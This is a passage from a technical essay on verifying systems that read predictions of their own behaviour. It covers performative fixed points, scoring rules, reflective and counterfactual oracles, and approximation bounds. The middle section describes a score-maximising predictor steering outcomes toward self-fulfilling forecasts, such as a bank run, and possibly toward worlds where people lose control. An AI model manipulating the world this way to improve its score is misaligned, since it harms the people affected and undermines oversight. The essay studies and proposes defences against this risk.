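Moving a report slightly away from a fixed point reduces accuracy very little, because the penalty grows with the square of the move. But the move also shifts the outcome in proportion to its size, and one direction usually makes the outcome easier to predict. For a small enough move in that direction, the gain from predictability therefore exceeds the penalty. This fails when a small change in the report has no effect on the outcome, or when shifting the outcome doesn't make it more predictable.

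Oesterheld and colleagues show that for every strictly proper scoring rule (one where only an honest report maximises the expected score) and every fixed point strictly between the extremes, some contraction has that fixed point but gives another report a better score. They also prove that if a smooth reaction map is drawn at random from a sufficiently spread-out distribution, then with probability 1 no optimal report is a fixed point, leaving aside reports that give some outcome a probability of 0 or 1. So even when the equilibrium is unique, a system that maximises its score may not reach it. If the verifier assumes 0.4 and the program reads the score-maximising report of 0, the verifier's self-model is wrong.

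It can't be wrong by an arbitrary amount, though. For an optimal report p, the bound is

‖p − f(p)‖ ≤ L ‖g(p)‖ / γ.

L is the steepest slope of the reaction map. The vector g(p) measures how fast an honest forecaster's expected score changes as the true probabilities change, and γ measures how sharply the score penalises a misreport. With two outcomes and squared error, the reported probability differs from the true one by at most L/2. If L is below 1, the report is also within L/(2(1 − L)) of the unique fixed point. For the program above, L is 0.5, so the bounds are 0.25 and 0.5. The actual distances are 0.2 and 0.4.

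Oesterheld and colleagues also measured typical errors in simulations with five outcomes and random linear reaction maps. In the 948 runs that finished, the optimal report was on average 0.10 from the true distribution and 0.15 from the fixed point. In this setting, the bound based on L alone was usually very loose.

With two outcomes, a better scoring rule can make the error as small as we like, but only if the penalty for the same mistake varies enormously from one forecast to another. In one construction, with L = 0.5 and a tolerance of 0.01, a mistake near a probability of 2/3 is penalized about 360 times as heavily as the same mistake near 1/2. Every rule that achieves such accuracy provably has this drawback, and the disparity grows exponentially as the tolerance shrinks. A model trained with such a rule may therefore barely learn to forecast probabilities near 1/2. With three or more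 outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors.

Even an accurate rule would not be neutral. When several fixed points exist, the rule for two outcomes still favours either the highest or the lowest.

### Learning procedures that do approach fixed points

Oesterheld and colleagues suggest changing the procedure instead of the score. At each step, the predictor treats the outcome probabilities that its last report produced as fixed and improves its report against them. The world reacts to the new report only after this improvement. A predictor that can't improve its report any further under this procedure is at a fixed point, because the best report against fixed probabilities is those probabilities.

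Repeated retraining and gradual retraining both work this way and reach fixed points under suitable conditions. So does *no-regret learning*, in which a forecaster's average score catches up with that of the best alternatives in hindsight. Under Oesterheld and colleagues' definition, a forecaster achieves this if and only if its average prediction error shrinks to zero. Prediction markets also come close to a fixed point if each trader is too small to move the price much.

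For f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, all of this leads to 0.4 rather than 0. When f has several fixed points, which one the system reaches depends on incidental facts such as the starting value. The predictor is then honest and doesn't choose among equilibria to improve its score, but a verifier still has to establish which basin of attraction it started in.

Participants in the discussion of the example program disagreed about which kind of selection a trained neural network will perform. One argued that a network good enough to predict a world containing itself must search for fixed points internally, and that training would shape this search to favor high-scoring ones. Another offered the procedure with q as a counterexample, because it resembles gradient descent and, starting from 0.5, climbs to the fixed point with the higher log loss. The answer probably depends on what training compares. Training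 rewards the network for causing better outcomes if it tries whole predictors in the world and keeps those with the best scores, but not if each update treats the latest outcomes as fixed.

Learning can also select among explanations that fit the data equally well. Jin (2026), in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, gives the example of a worker with poor results who is unsure of her ability and her circumstances. Her results fit the explanation that she has no ability, whatever her circumstances, but also one exact combination of positive ability and unfavourable circumstances that cancel out. Jin proves that Bayesian updating leads her to the first explanation. On a graph of ability against circumstances, the first explanation is a line and the second is a single point, so many more combinations lie close to the first and fit almost as well.

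The two explanations can imply different actions even though they fit the data so far equally well. If those actions change the data, the favoured explanation may change too. Jin shows that in some environments no action is stable, and the agent's behaviour cycles. This can happen even when the agent's model includes the truth, but only for exceptional true parameter values. One of the paper's applications is an agent that acts on a neural network's predictions. A verifier of such an agent has to show that its behaviour settles before asking which equilibrium it reaches.

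### How a choice among fixed points could steer the world

A system that can choose among self-fulfilling predictions can influence events even if it only answers questions, so this choice matters for safety beyond verification. Rubi and Johannes argue this in an Alignment Forum post, using the example of a trusted stock market predictor. As with the founder's startup, more than one forecast would come true, because people buy if the predictor forecasts a rise and sell if it forecasts a fall. Training that rewards low error gives the predictor an incentive to choose the forecast that makes the world more predictable.

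An example from Oesterheld and colleagues shows the incentive in numbers. A newspaper publishes a forecast p that a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run is then

f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

which has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The expected squared error is 0.09 at both 0.1 and 0.9, so a forecaster limited to fixed points would be indifferent between a probable run and an improbable one. Without that limit, its best report is that a run is certain. This makes a run 94.6 percent likely and reduces the expected error to 0.054. The best report on the optimistic side is about 0.03, with an error of about 0.078. A forecaster that maximises this score therefore pushes the bank towards a run because a run is slightly easier to predict.

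Rubi and Johannes fear that a powerful predictor could do this on a large scale, since the most predictable worlds may be ones in which people are dead or have lost control. The argument assumes that the predictor takes account of how its answer changes the world and that something rewards it for choosing well among the results. They would prefer a "consequence-blind" predictor, which chooses its answer without considering any effect the answer will have. They think training is unlikely to produce one by default and say that nobody knows how to make it more likely.

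The procedures that treat outcomes as fixed at each step remove the second premise. They don't guarantee a good result, since gradual updating in the bank example ends at 0.9 from any first forecast above 0.6. But a developer can inspect the first forecast, and a bad one doesn't become more likely to cause a bank run as the predictor becomes more capable.

### Choosing by an audited rule

Bengio and colleagues would have ordinary code, which they call the *scaffold*, make the choice instead of the predictor. For each candidate answer, the scaffold queries the predictor for the probability that would hold if the scaffold released that answer. It then looks for candidates that match the probability returned. If several match, it applies a written criterion, such as releasing the one with the lowest predicted probability of harm. If none match, it can release the candidate with the smallest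 residual, which is the gap between the candidate and the probability returned. Training does not reward the predictor for the effects of its released answers, so in their view training gives it no incentive to favour one candidate over another.

For the example program, with output 1 as the harm, the scaffold would release the prediction 0, and the program would read it and output 0. A verifier could then prove the specification from the scaffold's code, provided that the program takes its prediction from the scaffold, the harm estimates rank the candidates correctly, and the search finds 0. A search that starts at q = 0.5 and updates in small steps finds only 0.9, so the safer prediction 0 would not be among the candidates.

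Heitzig objects to leaving any choice to the system, because a capable system could learn to exploit the selection rule. Fixing the rule in advance addresses much of this objection. However, if the rule ranks candidates by the predictor's own harm estimates, a predictor that misjudges harm still influences the selection. Heitzig proposes instead to report a set of answers, using a rule that leaves nothing to choose.

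### Asking what would happen if nobody read the answer

A developer could also ask a question whose answer doesn't depend on the prediction. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose this in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. Their "oracle" is an AI system that only answers questions, not a reflective oracle. With a small probability, an *erasure* occurs, which means that nobody sees the system's answer and an automatic process later scores it against the real outcome. Otherwise, people read the answer and the system's reward is always zero.

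The system can therefore earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Its best answer is the expected outcome given that the answer is erased, and that outcome doesn't depend on what the answer was. This leaves one correct prediction, and the system gains nothing by using its answer to influence the outcome.

They tested the design on 26 fictional companies whose profits depended on the forecasts. If nobody saw the forecast, a company earned a fixed baseline profit. If people saw it, the company earned 70 percent of the baseline plus 60 percent of the forecast. A small neural network trained only on the erasures learned to predict the baseline almost perfectly, but its forecasts were still wrong whenever people read them. For example, a company with a baseline of 6 received a forecast of 6 and earned 7.8 when people read it. The self-consistent forecast was 10.5.

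This is the basis of Heitzig's objection to counterfactual questions. Anyone who reads the answer knows that the condition "nobody reads this" is false, so if the outcome depends on what readers believe, the answer describes a world other than the real one. The objection is serious for verification when the verifier uses the counterfactual answer as its self-model. The contrary program is the worst case. If it treats a missing prediction as a prediction of 0, it outputs 1, so the counterfactual forecast is 1. But when the program reads that forecast, it always outputs 0.

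But the verifier can instead calculate the behaviour directly if it knows which prediction the system will read and how the system reacts, as we did in getting 7.8 from 6. This works even if the prediction is wrong, as long as the verifier knows it in advance. The counterfactual design makes that easier because there is just one right answer. The difficult part is then knowing the reaction map at that one prediction.

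The design also works less well when there are several systems. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second system the same question after an erasure. The first system may predict this, and would then forecast a world in which people read the second system's answer. Rubi and Johannes describe the same problem between companies. Suppose OpenAI and DeepMind each ask a counterfactual predictor about semiconductor prices. Each predictor assumes that nobody will read its own answer but that people will read the other's. The two forecasts can agree only at a fixed point, so the original problem returns.

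### Building in a preference for good equilibria

In the theory of reflective oracles, the corresponding idea is an oracle that selects good fixed points. *Cooperative Oracles Introduction*, a LessWrong post, describes a *cooperative oracle*, a reflective oracle whose choices are roughly *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other available fixed point would make one of the programs involved better off without making another worse off. The oracle must still answer accurately and the programs still follow their code, so the Pareto criterion only affects the outcome when there are several fixed points.

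Any cooperative oracle rules out the equilibrium in which the two delivery robots choose sides at random, because both do better if both keep left or both keep right. As long as the robots share the oracle, the verifier can therefore prove that they never collide, even if it doesn't know which side they keep to.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the result depends on the players' code. If each player cooperates with the probability it predicts for the other, every probability from 0 to 1 is a fixed point, and a cooperative oracle selects full cooperation. But if one player cooperates even slightly less often than it predicts the other will, mutual defection is the only fixed point, so the oracle must select it.

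The definition also has to specify whose interests count. Suppose a jailer wants both prisoners to serve long sentences. Any change that helps the prisoners hurts the jailer, so if the jailer counts, every outcome is Pareto optimal and the criterion excludes nothing. The cooperative oracle therefore ignores third parties that the players' programs don't refer to.

This exclusion is a problem for safety because the people a specification protects are often third parties. If two companies' pricing programs refer only to each other, the equilibrium that is best for both may have high prices, and their customers are excluded, like the jailer. A developer who wants the oracle to protect customers has to write their interests into the programs, because otherwise a "good" equilibrium is one that is good for the systems under test.

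There is also a technical obstacle to getting the equilibrium we want. One theorem shows that for any equilibrium of a finite game, some reflective oracle makes the players play it, but the theorem applies only if each player's behaviour changes continuously with its predictions. Players who switch abruptly to the better option don't meet this condition. Kakutani's theorem can't always be used instead, because it requires convexity, and the behaviours that random answers on exact ties produce needn't form a convex set, as the following example shows.

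Player A tosses a fair coin. Player B asks the oracle whether A outputs 1 with probability greater than 0.5. The probability is exactly 0.5, so the oracle may answer yes with any probability q. If the answer is no, B makes move 3. If it is yes, B asks the same question again, then makes move 1 if the second answer is yes and move 2 if it is no.

| Oracle's probability of yes | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 |
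|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of these two rows | 62.5% | 12.5% | 25% |
| 0.79, the value that gives 62.5% for move 1 | 62.5% | 16.6% | 20.9% |

The set is not convex, because a convex set would have to contain the average in the third row, and no oracle produces that average. B makes move 1 with probability q², so only q ≈ 0.79 gives the right frequency for that move, and the other two frequencies are then wrong.

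The agents of Fallenstein and colleagues avoid this difficulty because each makes only one query, and a separate theorem covers them. For policies that combine several queries, a developer can't assume that every equilibrium they calculate is one that some oracle would produce without proving it for those policies.

### When a system doesn't compute its only solution

A system may never reach its only consistent solution, as happens with the contrary program when its predictions are delayed. The designers of Esterel, a programming language for systems such as controllers that react to inputs in discrete steps, met this problem long ago. Esterel treats everything within a step as simultaneous, so two signals can each depend on the other in the same step, much as the example program depends on a prediction of its own present output.

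One natural requirement is that the equations for each step have exactly one solution. Berry (2002), in *The Constructive Semantics of Pure Esterel*, discusses this kind of logical correctness, but the semantics in the title is stricter. A circuit with a single signal shows why:

X = X or not X.

In ordinary logic, the only solution is X = 1. If X were 0, the right side would be "0 or 1", which is 1, contradicting X = 0.

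Kiel University's *Synchronous Languages Lecture 07* shows what can happen when somebody builds this circuit. Signals take time to travel through wires and gates. In the lecture's example, the negated signal takes two time units to come back and the plain one takes four, so

x(t) = not x(t − 2) or x(t − 4).

If the signal is 0 before the start, its values repeat the pattern 1, 1, 0, 0 forever. A unique logical solution exists, but the circuit never settles on it. A verifier that assumed X = 1 would be wrong half the time.

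Constructive semantics accepts a solution only if we can derive it step by step without first assuming a value for X. In the program X = "X or not X", X starts out unknown, so "not X" and "X or not X" are unknown too, and the compiler rejects the program. Constructive semantics doesn't allow the classical argument that X must be either 0 or 1, because the circuit has no way to carry it out. The circuits that pass this test are the ones that stabilise whatever the delays.

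The test doesn't forbid circular dependence. The lecture gives the example of two outputs that depend on each other and on an input I:

- O₁ = I and O₂
- O₂ = (not I) and O₁

If I is 0, O₁ is 0 whatever O₂ is, so O₂ is also 0. If I is 1, O₂ is 0 whatever O₁ is, so O₁ is also 0. The circuit always stabilises because the input determines one output regardless of the other, and that output then determines the other.

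A developer could apply a similar test to a policy that queries a predictor about itself. The example program fails because, before we know the oracle's answer, the probability of output 1 could be 0 or 0.9, and these require different answers. The program would pass if its probability of outputting 1 after a yes were 0.2 instead of 0.9. It would then output 1 with probability at most 0.2, whatever the oracle answered. Since this is below 0.3, the answer to (M, 0.3) would have to be no, and the program would always output 0. The verifier can derive this behaviour without first guessing a self-model, and the result holds for every reflective oracle. However, the test also rejects some policies that behave the same under every reflective oracle, such as the contrary program.

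## When an approximate fixed point is close enough

The verifiers discussed so far know their fixed points exactly. A verifier that searches numerically usually stops at a prediction p for which the reaction map f gives a value f(p) close to p, and checks the specification at p. The *residual* is the distance between p and f(p), which the verifier can calculate by evaluating f once. But the verifier usually needs the distance from p to a true fixed point, which can be large even when the residual is tiny.

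### A residual of 0.0007 and an error of 0.7

Suppose other drivers act on a prediction p of how often an autonomous car gives way at a junction, and the reaction map is

g(p) = p − (p − 0.1)((p − 0.8)² + 0.001).

The specification requires the car to give way at least half of the time.

At p = 0.8, the last bracket equals 0.001, so g(0.8) = 0.8 − 0.7 × 0.001 = 0.7993 and the residual is 0.0007. A search that accepts any residual below 0.001 can stop here, and the verifier then certifies a car that gives way about 80 percent of the time. But p is a fixed point only if the product that g subtracts is zero. The last bracket is never below 0.001, so the only fixed point is p = 0.1, and at equilibrium the car gives way 10 percent of the time.

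Watching the system for a while would not reveal the mistake. If the prediction starts at 0.8 and the drivers and the car keep adjusting to each other, the prediction is still about 0.785 after 20 rounds and takes more than 70 rounds to fall below 0.5.

The residual is useful because it measures the error of a prediction that the system reads. If the developer fixes the prediction at 0.8 and nobody updates it, the car gives way with probability 0.7993, so the verifier is wrong by only 0.0007. The distance to a fixed point matters when the prediction keeps changing, or when the system uses another predictor that has already reached a true fixed point.

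### The margin a specification needs

For a contraction, a small residual does limit the distance. Let c be the contraction factor, r the residual of p, and p\* the fixed point. The distance from p to f(p) is r, and the distance from f(p) to p\* is at most c times the distance from p to p\*. Therefore

|p − p\*| ≤ r + c |p − p\*|, which gives |p − p\*| ≤ r / (1 − c).

*On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points* (Etessami and Yannakakis, 2010) proves this bound for any number of dimensions. It points out that a map may be a contraction under one measure of distance but not another, so the verifier has to use the same measure throughout.

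If the specification limits the probability of output 1 to L, the verifier can certify the equilibrium when p + r/(1 − c) ≤ L. For example, the program with f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p has a fixed point of 0.4, which is within a limit of 0.5. At p = 0.47, the residual is 0.035 and the margin is 0.07, so the upper bound is 0.54 and the verifier can't certify the equilibrium. Another update gives p = 0.435 with a margin of 0.035, which lowers the bound to 0.47 and lets the verifier certify it.

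The margin grows quickly as c approaches 1. For a residual of 0.001:

| Contraction factor c | Margin |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.002 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 |
| 0.999 | 1 |

In the last row, the margin covers every possible probability, so the residual proves nothing.

The derivation uses only the fact that f brings p closer to p\*. The map g isn't a contraction, since its slope reaches about 1.16, but it does bring every prediction closer to 0.1. At 0.8, it removes one thousandth of the distance, so c = 0.999. The bound is then 0.0007/0.001 = 0.7, which is exactly the distance from 0.8 to 0.1. But we had to know the fixed point to find this c.

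### Two kinds of approximation

Etessami and Yannakakis call p a *weak* ε-fixed point if its residual is below ε, and a *strong* ε-fixed point if it lies within ε of a true fixed point. They compare a point that is weak but not strong to a physical system that is slightly off balance but far from any position where it would come to rest.

For any one continuous map, a prediction with a small enough residual is close to a fixed point. With g, every prediction with a residual below 0.0006 is within 0.002 of the fixed point. But the calculation at 0.8 doesn't show that the tolerance has to be 0.0006 rather than 0.001. If the constant in g were a millionth instead of a thousandth, even a tolerance of 0.000001 would be too loose.

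Standard algorithms look for weak fixed points. Herbert Scarf's classic method divides the set of probability distributions into tiny cells and labels each corner of a cell with an action whose probability the map lowers there. It then moves from cell to cell until it finds one whose corners together carry all the labels. Because the corners are close together, the map can't raise any action's probability by much anywhere in that cell. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the map can't lower any of them by much either. Every point in the cell therefore has a small residual, but the cell may not contain a fixed point.

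Finding a strong approximation can be much harder, even when there is only one equilibrium. Etessami and Yannakakis construct four-player games with a single Nash equilibrium, in which the fourth player takes a particular action with probability either 0 or 1. They prove that determining whether the probability is 0 or 1 is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots of whole numbers is at most a given whole number. That comparison is difficult because the two sides can be extremely close. When the paper appeared, researchers had been trying since the 1970s, without success, to show even that every correct answer has a proof that a computer can check efficiently. Accepting a rough estimate of the fourth player's probability doesn't make the problem easier, because any estimate with an error below one half would reveal whether the probability is 0 or 1.

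The same construction shows how misleading a small residual can be. The game produces a very small number by repeatedly squaring 1/2, and ten squarings give 2⁻¹⁰²⁴, which is less than 10⁻³⁰⁸. The fourth player's two actions differ in expected payoff by less than this number, and in equilibrium the player always takes the better one. If we switch the player to the worse action and keep everyone else's strategy fixed, no player can gain more than 10⁻³⁰⁸ by deviating. The resulting strategies would pass any practical test for an equilibrium, yet they get the fourth player's behaviour completely wrong. But an agent that uses ordinary computer arithmetic couldn't tell the two payoffs apart, so the exact equilibrium isn't a reliable forecast of that agent's behaviour either.

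Two-player games don't have this problem. Etessami and Yannakakis prove that, for any distance the verifier requires, some tolerance with a manageable number of digits guarantees it.

The residual can also be much smaller than the distance to the fixed point in ordinary verification problems. For example, if a program halts with probability 1/2 and otherwise calls itself twice, the probability x that it eventually halts satisfies x = 1/2 + x²/2, whose only solution is 1. At x = 0.98, the residual is 0.0002, but the distance is 0.02, a hundred times as large. Etessami and Yannakakis note that for recursive random programs in general, weak approximations are easy to compute, but there is no known way to use them to approximate the probability of halting.

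*On the Complexity of Exact Autobidding Equilibria* (2026) applies the same distinction to models of automated bidding. It proves that finding a point near an exact equilibrium of these models is as hard as finding a point near an exact fixed point of any map built from basic arithmetic, minimum and maximum.

These results are about finding any fixed point. Finding the one that a particular system reaches can be harder. *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (Yannakakis, 2008) describes a network of units that are each on or off, where one unit at a time switches if its state disagrees with its inputs. The network always settles into a stable state. Checking whether a proposed state is stable is easy, but finding a stable state that the network can reach from a given start is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount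 of memory and no limit on time.

### The cost of finding a performatively stable model

Let ρ be the ratio that must be below 1 for repeated retraining to be a contraction. As ρ approaches 1 from below, the number of retraining rounds and the margin r/(1 − ρ) both grow without limit.

Anagnostides and colleagues show that finding a stable model just above this threshold can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. Their result applies even to weak approximations, because they measure approximation by a gap that is closely related to the residual. For a small gap ε, the result holds even if ρ is at most 1 + ε/0.0147. If the required gap is 0.001, for example, the problem is already hard when ρ is at most about 1.07. The hard cases use squared error and data that shift linearly with the model, so the difficulty doesn't come from a complicated loss.

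Their proof hides a hard problem inside a map that barely moves. Let T be a map whose fixed points are hard to find, and let the data respond so that retraining takes p to

(1 − λ)p + λT(p), where λ is small.

This map has the same fixed points as T, but ρ is only slightly above 1, and the residual at each point is λ times the residual for T. A weak approximation for this map therefore gives one for T, at a looser tolerance.

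A verifier can learn little from a residual without knowing how fast the system updates. For f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, the prediction 0.9 has a residual of 0.25 and is 0.5 from the fixed point. If the developer makes each update move only one hundredth of the way from p to f(p), the residual falls to 0.0025, but the distance is still 0.5. The contraction factor rises from 0.5 to 0.995, so r/(1 − c) is still a correct bound on the distance. But a verifier who stops whenever the residual is below 0.01, regardless of the contraction factor, would accept 0.9.

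If ρ is at most 1 + ε, an algorithm by Anagnostides and colleagues finds a model with a gap on the order of ε^(1/4). Its running time grows polynomially with the number of parameters and the number of digits in ε. But the bound r/(1 − ρ) doesn't apply when ρ is 1 or more, so a verifier can't assume that this nearly stable model is close to a truly stable one.

### When the reaction map is slightly wrong

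Even a verifier that solves for the fixed point exactly relies on a model whose numbers come from measurements, and a small error in those numbers can change which fixed points exist. If the example program's probability of output 1 after a yes is 0.31 instead of 0.9, the fixed points are 0, 0.3 and 0.31. If it is 0.29, the program can never output 1 with probability 0.3 or more, so the oracle must answer no, and the only fixed point is 0.

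An error of 0.02 in the verifier's estimate of a can hide a violation. Suppose the program must output 1 with probability at most 0.2, the true value of a is 0.31, and the verifier's estimate is 0.29. The verifier correctly proves that its model of the program never outputs 1, whichever reflective oracle the model uses. The model has only one equilibrium, so the verifier doesn't need to know the selection rule. But the real program may output 1 with probability 0.31, which is over the limit.

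Errors of this size are common. If the true value of a is 0.31, a tester who supplies the answer yes 1,000 times and counts the outputs will get an estimate below 0.3 about one time in four.

The verifier can also use residuals to allow for errors in the model. Any prediction p with residual r is an exact fixed point of another map, which adds p − f(p) to every output of f and clips the results to between 0 and 1. The two maps never differ by more than r. So if the model may be wrong by up to η, the verifier can't rule out any prediction with a residual of η or less. It can reject 0.8 as an equilibrium of the car at the junction only if it knows the reaction map to within 0.0007. In the example program with the estimate a = 0.29, the predictions from 0.3 to 0.31 all have residuals of at most 0.02. A verifier that allowed for an error of 0.02 would have found them and withheld the certificate.

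For contractions, the same allowance goes into the margin. If the model f has contraction factor c and differs from the real reaction map by at most η, every real fixed point is within

(r + η) / (1 − c)

of p. The derivation is the one above with one more step, from the model's output to the real one. With c = 0.5, r = 0.001 and η = 0.02, the margin is 0.042, almost all of it due to the model. Rounding errors in the verifier's own arithmetic count towards η as well. The example program jumps at 0.3, so it has no contraction factor and no margin of this kind.

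### Fixed points that survive small changes

In 1950, the mathematician M. K. Fort called a fixed point *essential* if small errors in the map can't remove it. More precisely, a fixed point p of a map f is essential if for every positive distance d there is some positive η such that every continuous map within η of f has a fixed point within d of p.

The map g from the junction helps to show the difference. Replace its constant 0.001 by k.

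| Constant k | Fixed points |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0.1 and 0.8 |
| −0.001 | 0.1, 0.768 and 0.832 |

When k = 0, the graph touches the diagonal at 0.8 without crossing it. This fixed point is not essential, because the slightest increase in k removes it. The fixed point at 0.1 is essential, because the graph crosses the diagonal there and a small change moves the crossing without removing it.

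With more dimensions, mathematicians use the *index*, a whole number that counts crossings, signed by direction. For a single probability, a crossing from above the diagonal to below it counts as +1, a crossing the other way as −1, and touching without crossing as 0. *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection in Generic Extensive-Form Games* (Govindan and Wilson, 2025) cites a theorem by O'Neill that a fixed point is robust in this sense exactly when its index is not zero.

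Some maps have no essential fixed points. In the earlier example, two players each cooperate with the probability they predict for the other, so every probability from 0 to 1 is a fixed point. If they cooperate slightly less than predicted, the only fixed point is 0, and if they cooperate slightly more, it is 1. No single prediction is close to a fixed point in both cases, but the set as a whole is robust because any nearby map has a fixed point somewhere in it.

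Game theorists therefore look for robust sets of equilibria. In 1986, Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens considered games in which players must give each action a tiny minimum probability, called a tremble. A closed set of equilibria is *stable* if every such game with small enough trembles has an equilibrium near the set, and no smaller closed set inside it has this property. Mertens later strengthened the definition. Govindan and Wilson contrast stable sets with essential sets, which must have an equilibrium nearby after any small enough change in the payoffs, not only after trembles. Essential sets are therefore better suited to a verifier that has estimated the players' utilities with some error. Both kinds can be hard to identify, and Govindan and Wilson call checking the conditions for stability in applications a forbidding task.

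These notions have three limitations for a verifier. First, "close enough" may mean very close. In the program with a = 0.31, the fixed points 0.3 and 0.31 are both essential, yet lowering a by 0.02 removes them. Second, new fixed points can still appear elsewhere. A map's only fixed point is always essential, as 0 is in the program with a = 0.29, but raising a by 0.02 adds two more. Third, the system may not reach a given essential fixed point. In the original program, 0.3 is essential, but the slightest disturbance sends the gradually updated oracle to 0 or 0.9.

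### Approximating a reflective oracle

A system built on a reflective oracle would also have to use an approximation. Some reflective oracles are limit computable, so they can be approximated better and better, but Wyeth and colleagues point out that the precision of the approximation is unknown at any given time.

No reflective oracle is estimable, meaning that no ordinary computer can approximate its probabilities to whatever precision we choose in advance. Suppose a computer could always estimate the oracle's probability of answering yes to within 0.1. We could then write a program D that calculates this estimate for the query (D, 0.5), outputs 0 if the estimate is above one half, and outputs 1 otherwise. D doesn't consult the oracle and always halts. If D outputs 1, the oracle must answer yes with certainty, so the estimate is at least 0.9 and D outputs 0. If D outputs 0, the oracle must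 answer no, so the estimate is at most 0.1 and D outputs 1. Both cases are contradictory. The contrary program doesn't lead to this contradiction because the oracle can answer it at random, whereas D makes no random choices.

Therefore, no computable rule can give, for every query, a number of steps that is enough for a given accuracy. An approximation may output no for (M, 0.3) for the first billion steps and then switch permanently to yes. A certificate based on the early answer would be wrong about a system that uses the final oracle, and the verifier would have had no general test to detect the error. The verifier can still prove the answer for some programs. For example, we know the exact answer for the contrary program without running any approximation.

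A developer who deploys an approximation can stop it at some step and give that frozen version to both the program and the verifier. However, the frozen version may not be reflective. It might answer yes to (M, 0.3) but no to (M, 0.5), because answers to different queries settle at different times. The example program would then output 1 with probability 0.9, while a verifier that queried (M, 0.5) would conclude that the probability was at most 0.5. It is safer to measure how often the frozen version answers yes to (M, 0.3) and multiply that frequency, q, by 0.9 to get the probability that the program outputs 1. This calculation is correct however far the approximation is from any reflective oracle.

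### Equilibria that depend on exact ties

In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), Dean Foster and Peyton Young argue that tiny uncertainties about payoffs can prevent players from ever learning to predict one another. Their example is Matching Pennies with snacks as prizes. If both players choose heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and if both choose tails, B buys A a milkshake. If the coins differ, A buys B a coke or a bag of chips. Each player knows only their own tastes.

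The argument has three steps:

- Suppose both players predict well and neither randomises. Each then knows what the other will do, but in Matching Pennies one of them would always want to switch. So at least one player must be randomising.
- A rational player randomises only if both actions have exactly the same expected utility. If B expects A to choose heads with probability 0.127, for example, B's utilities for the four outcomes have to satisfy one particular equation.
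- B's forecast can depend only on B's initial beliefs and the moves so far, so only finitely many forecasts are possible in any round. If nature draws B's utilities from a continuous range, the probability that they satisfy any of these equations is zero.

At least one player is therefore predicting badly. Foster and Young extend the result to players who plan ahead, to every learning rule based on observed actions, and to a large class of similar games, however small the random part of the payoffs is. With probability 1, play doesn't come close to a Nash equilibrium and at least one player never learns to predict, meaning that the average squared error of that player's forecasts does not shrink to zero.

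An outside observer might not notice this, because the long-run frequencies of the players' choices can still converge to the equilibrium. Foster and Young point out that this happens under some simple learning rules. A verifier that assumes a 50 percent chance of heads could then be right about the average over many rounds but wrong about each round, because the player is certain to choose one side.

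This appears to contradict the result of Wyeth and colleagues that players who share a reflective oracle learn to predict each other and approach an equilibrium. They reply that Foster and Young's random payoffs can't occur in their setting. There are only countably many programs, each with a positive prior probability, so nobody can add an arbitrary real number to a payoff. They also argue that the oracle can create the ties that players need. Some programs in the players' beliefs never halt, and the oracle sets their output probabilities, which can shift expected utilities enough to make those of two actions exactly equal.

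Both results hold under their own assumptions, but Foster and Young's assumptions are closer to a system someone could build. Their players learn from observed moves, as trained predictors do. The oracle, by contrast, can answer queries about programs that have the payoffs written into them, and it can adjust its answers until a tie is exact. An approximate oracle would usually miss the tie, and the player would then choose one action with certainty. Likewise, if the contrary program reads a predicted probability of 0.5001 instead of consulting an oracle, it outputs 0 every time.

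A developer can avoid relying on ties by giving the players the delivery robots' smooth choice rule, in which k measures how sharply a player favours the better option. An error of η in the difference between the expected utilities then changes the probability of heads by at most kη/4. The drawback, as with the robots, is that a player sometimes takes the worse action.

### How errors add up over a long run

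The errors so far concern a single prediction, but a certificate usually has to cover many steps. Suppose that at each step, given the same history, the self-model's probability for any event differs from the system's by at most ε. We can then run the model and the system side by side with shared random numbers so that, at each step, they take the same action with probability at least 1 − ε. They agree for all n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, the same factor that Dalrymple and colleagues use to account for errors in the world model. The probability of a violation can therefore differ between the model and the system by at most 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is roughly nε when nε is small. For ε = 0.001, this bound is about 0.095 after 100 steps.

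How a proof adds up errors greatly affects the accuracy it requires. Foster and Young also need to control forecasts over many rounds, and they bound the error for each possible history separately, by (1 + ε)ʲ − 1 after j rounds. Two players with two actions each can produce 4ʲ histories, so the proof assumes a per-round error that shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. That is enough to prove an impossibility theorem, but a verifier using this method would require far more accuracy than necessary.

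The calculation so far took the per-step error as given. When each prediction feeds into the next, that error can itself grow. If every round multiplies the previous error by at most c and adds a new error of up to 0.001, the bound on the error develops as follows:

| Factor c | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 0.9 | 0.0065 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 1.1 | 0.016 | above 1, so no bound |

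With c = 0.5, the prediction never drifts by more than 0.002, however long the system runs. Whether that is good enough depends on the specification. If the specification limits the average frequency of output 1, a margin of 0.002 is enough for a run of any length. If it limits the probability that output 1 ever occurs, the errors add up, and with an error of 0.002 per round, the predicted probability can be off by up to 0.86 after 1,000 rounds. To keep that difference below 0.01, the verifier would need a per-round error of about 0.00001. Estimating a probability near one half that precisely from test runs alone would take billions of runs.

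## Sets wide enough to contain the real policy

A verifier that can't measure a prediction this precisely can use a set of predictions instead of one. If the set contains whatever the deployed system does, the self-model is sound. An *equilibrium cover* is a set that contains every fixed point of the reaction map. A verifier can build this set without knowing how many fixed points there are or which one the system will reach.

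### Starting with every prediction

The verifier starts with the set of all possible predictions, applies the reaction map to the whole set, and collects every behaviour that can result. It then applies the map to this new set, and repeats.

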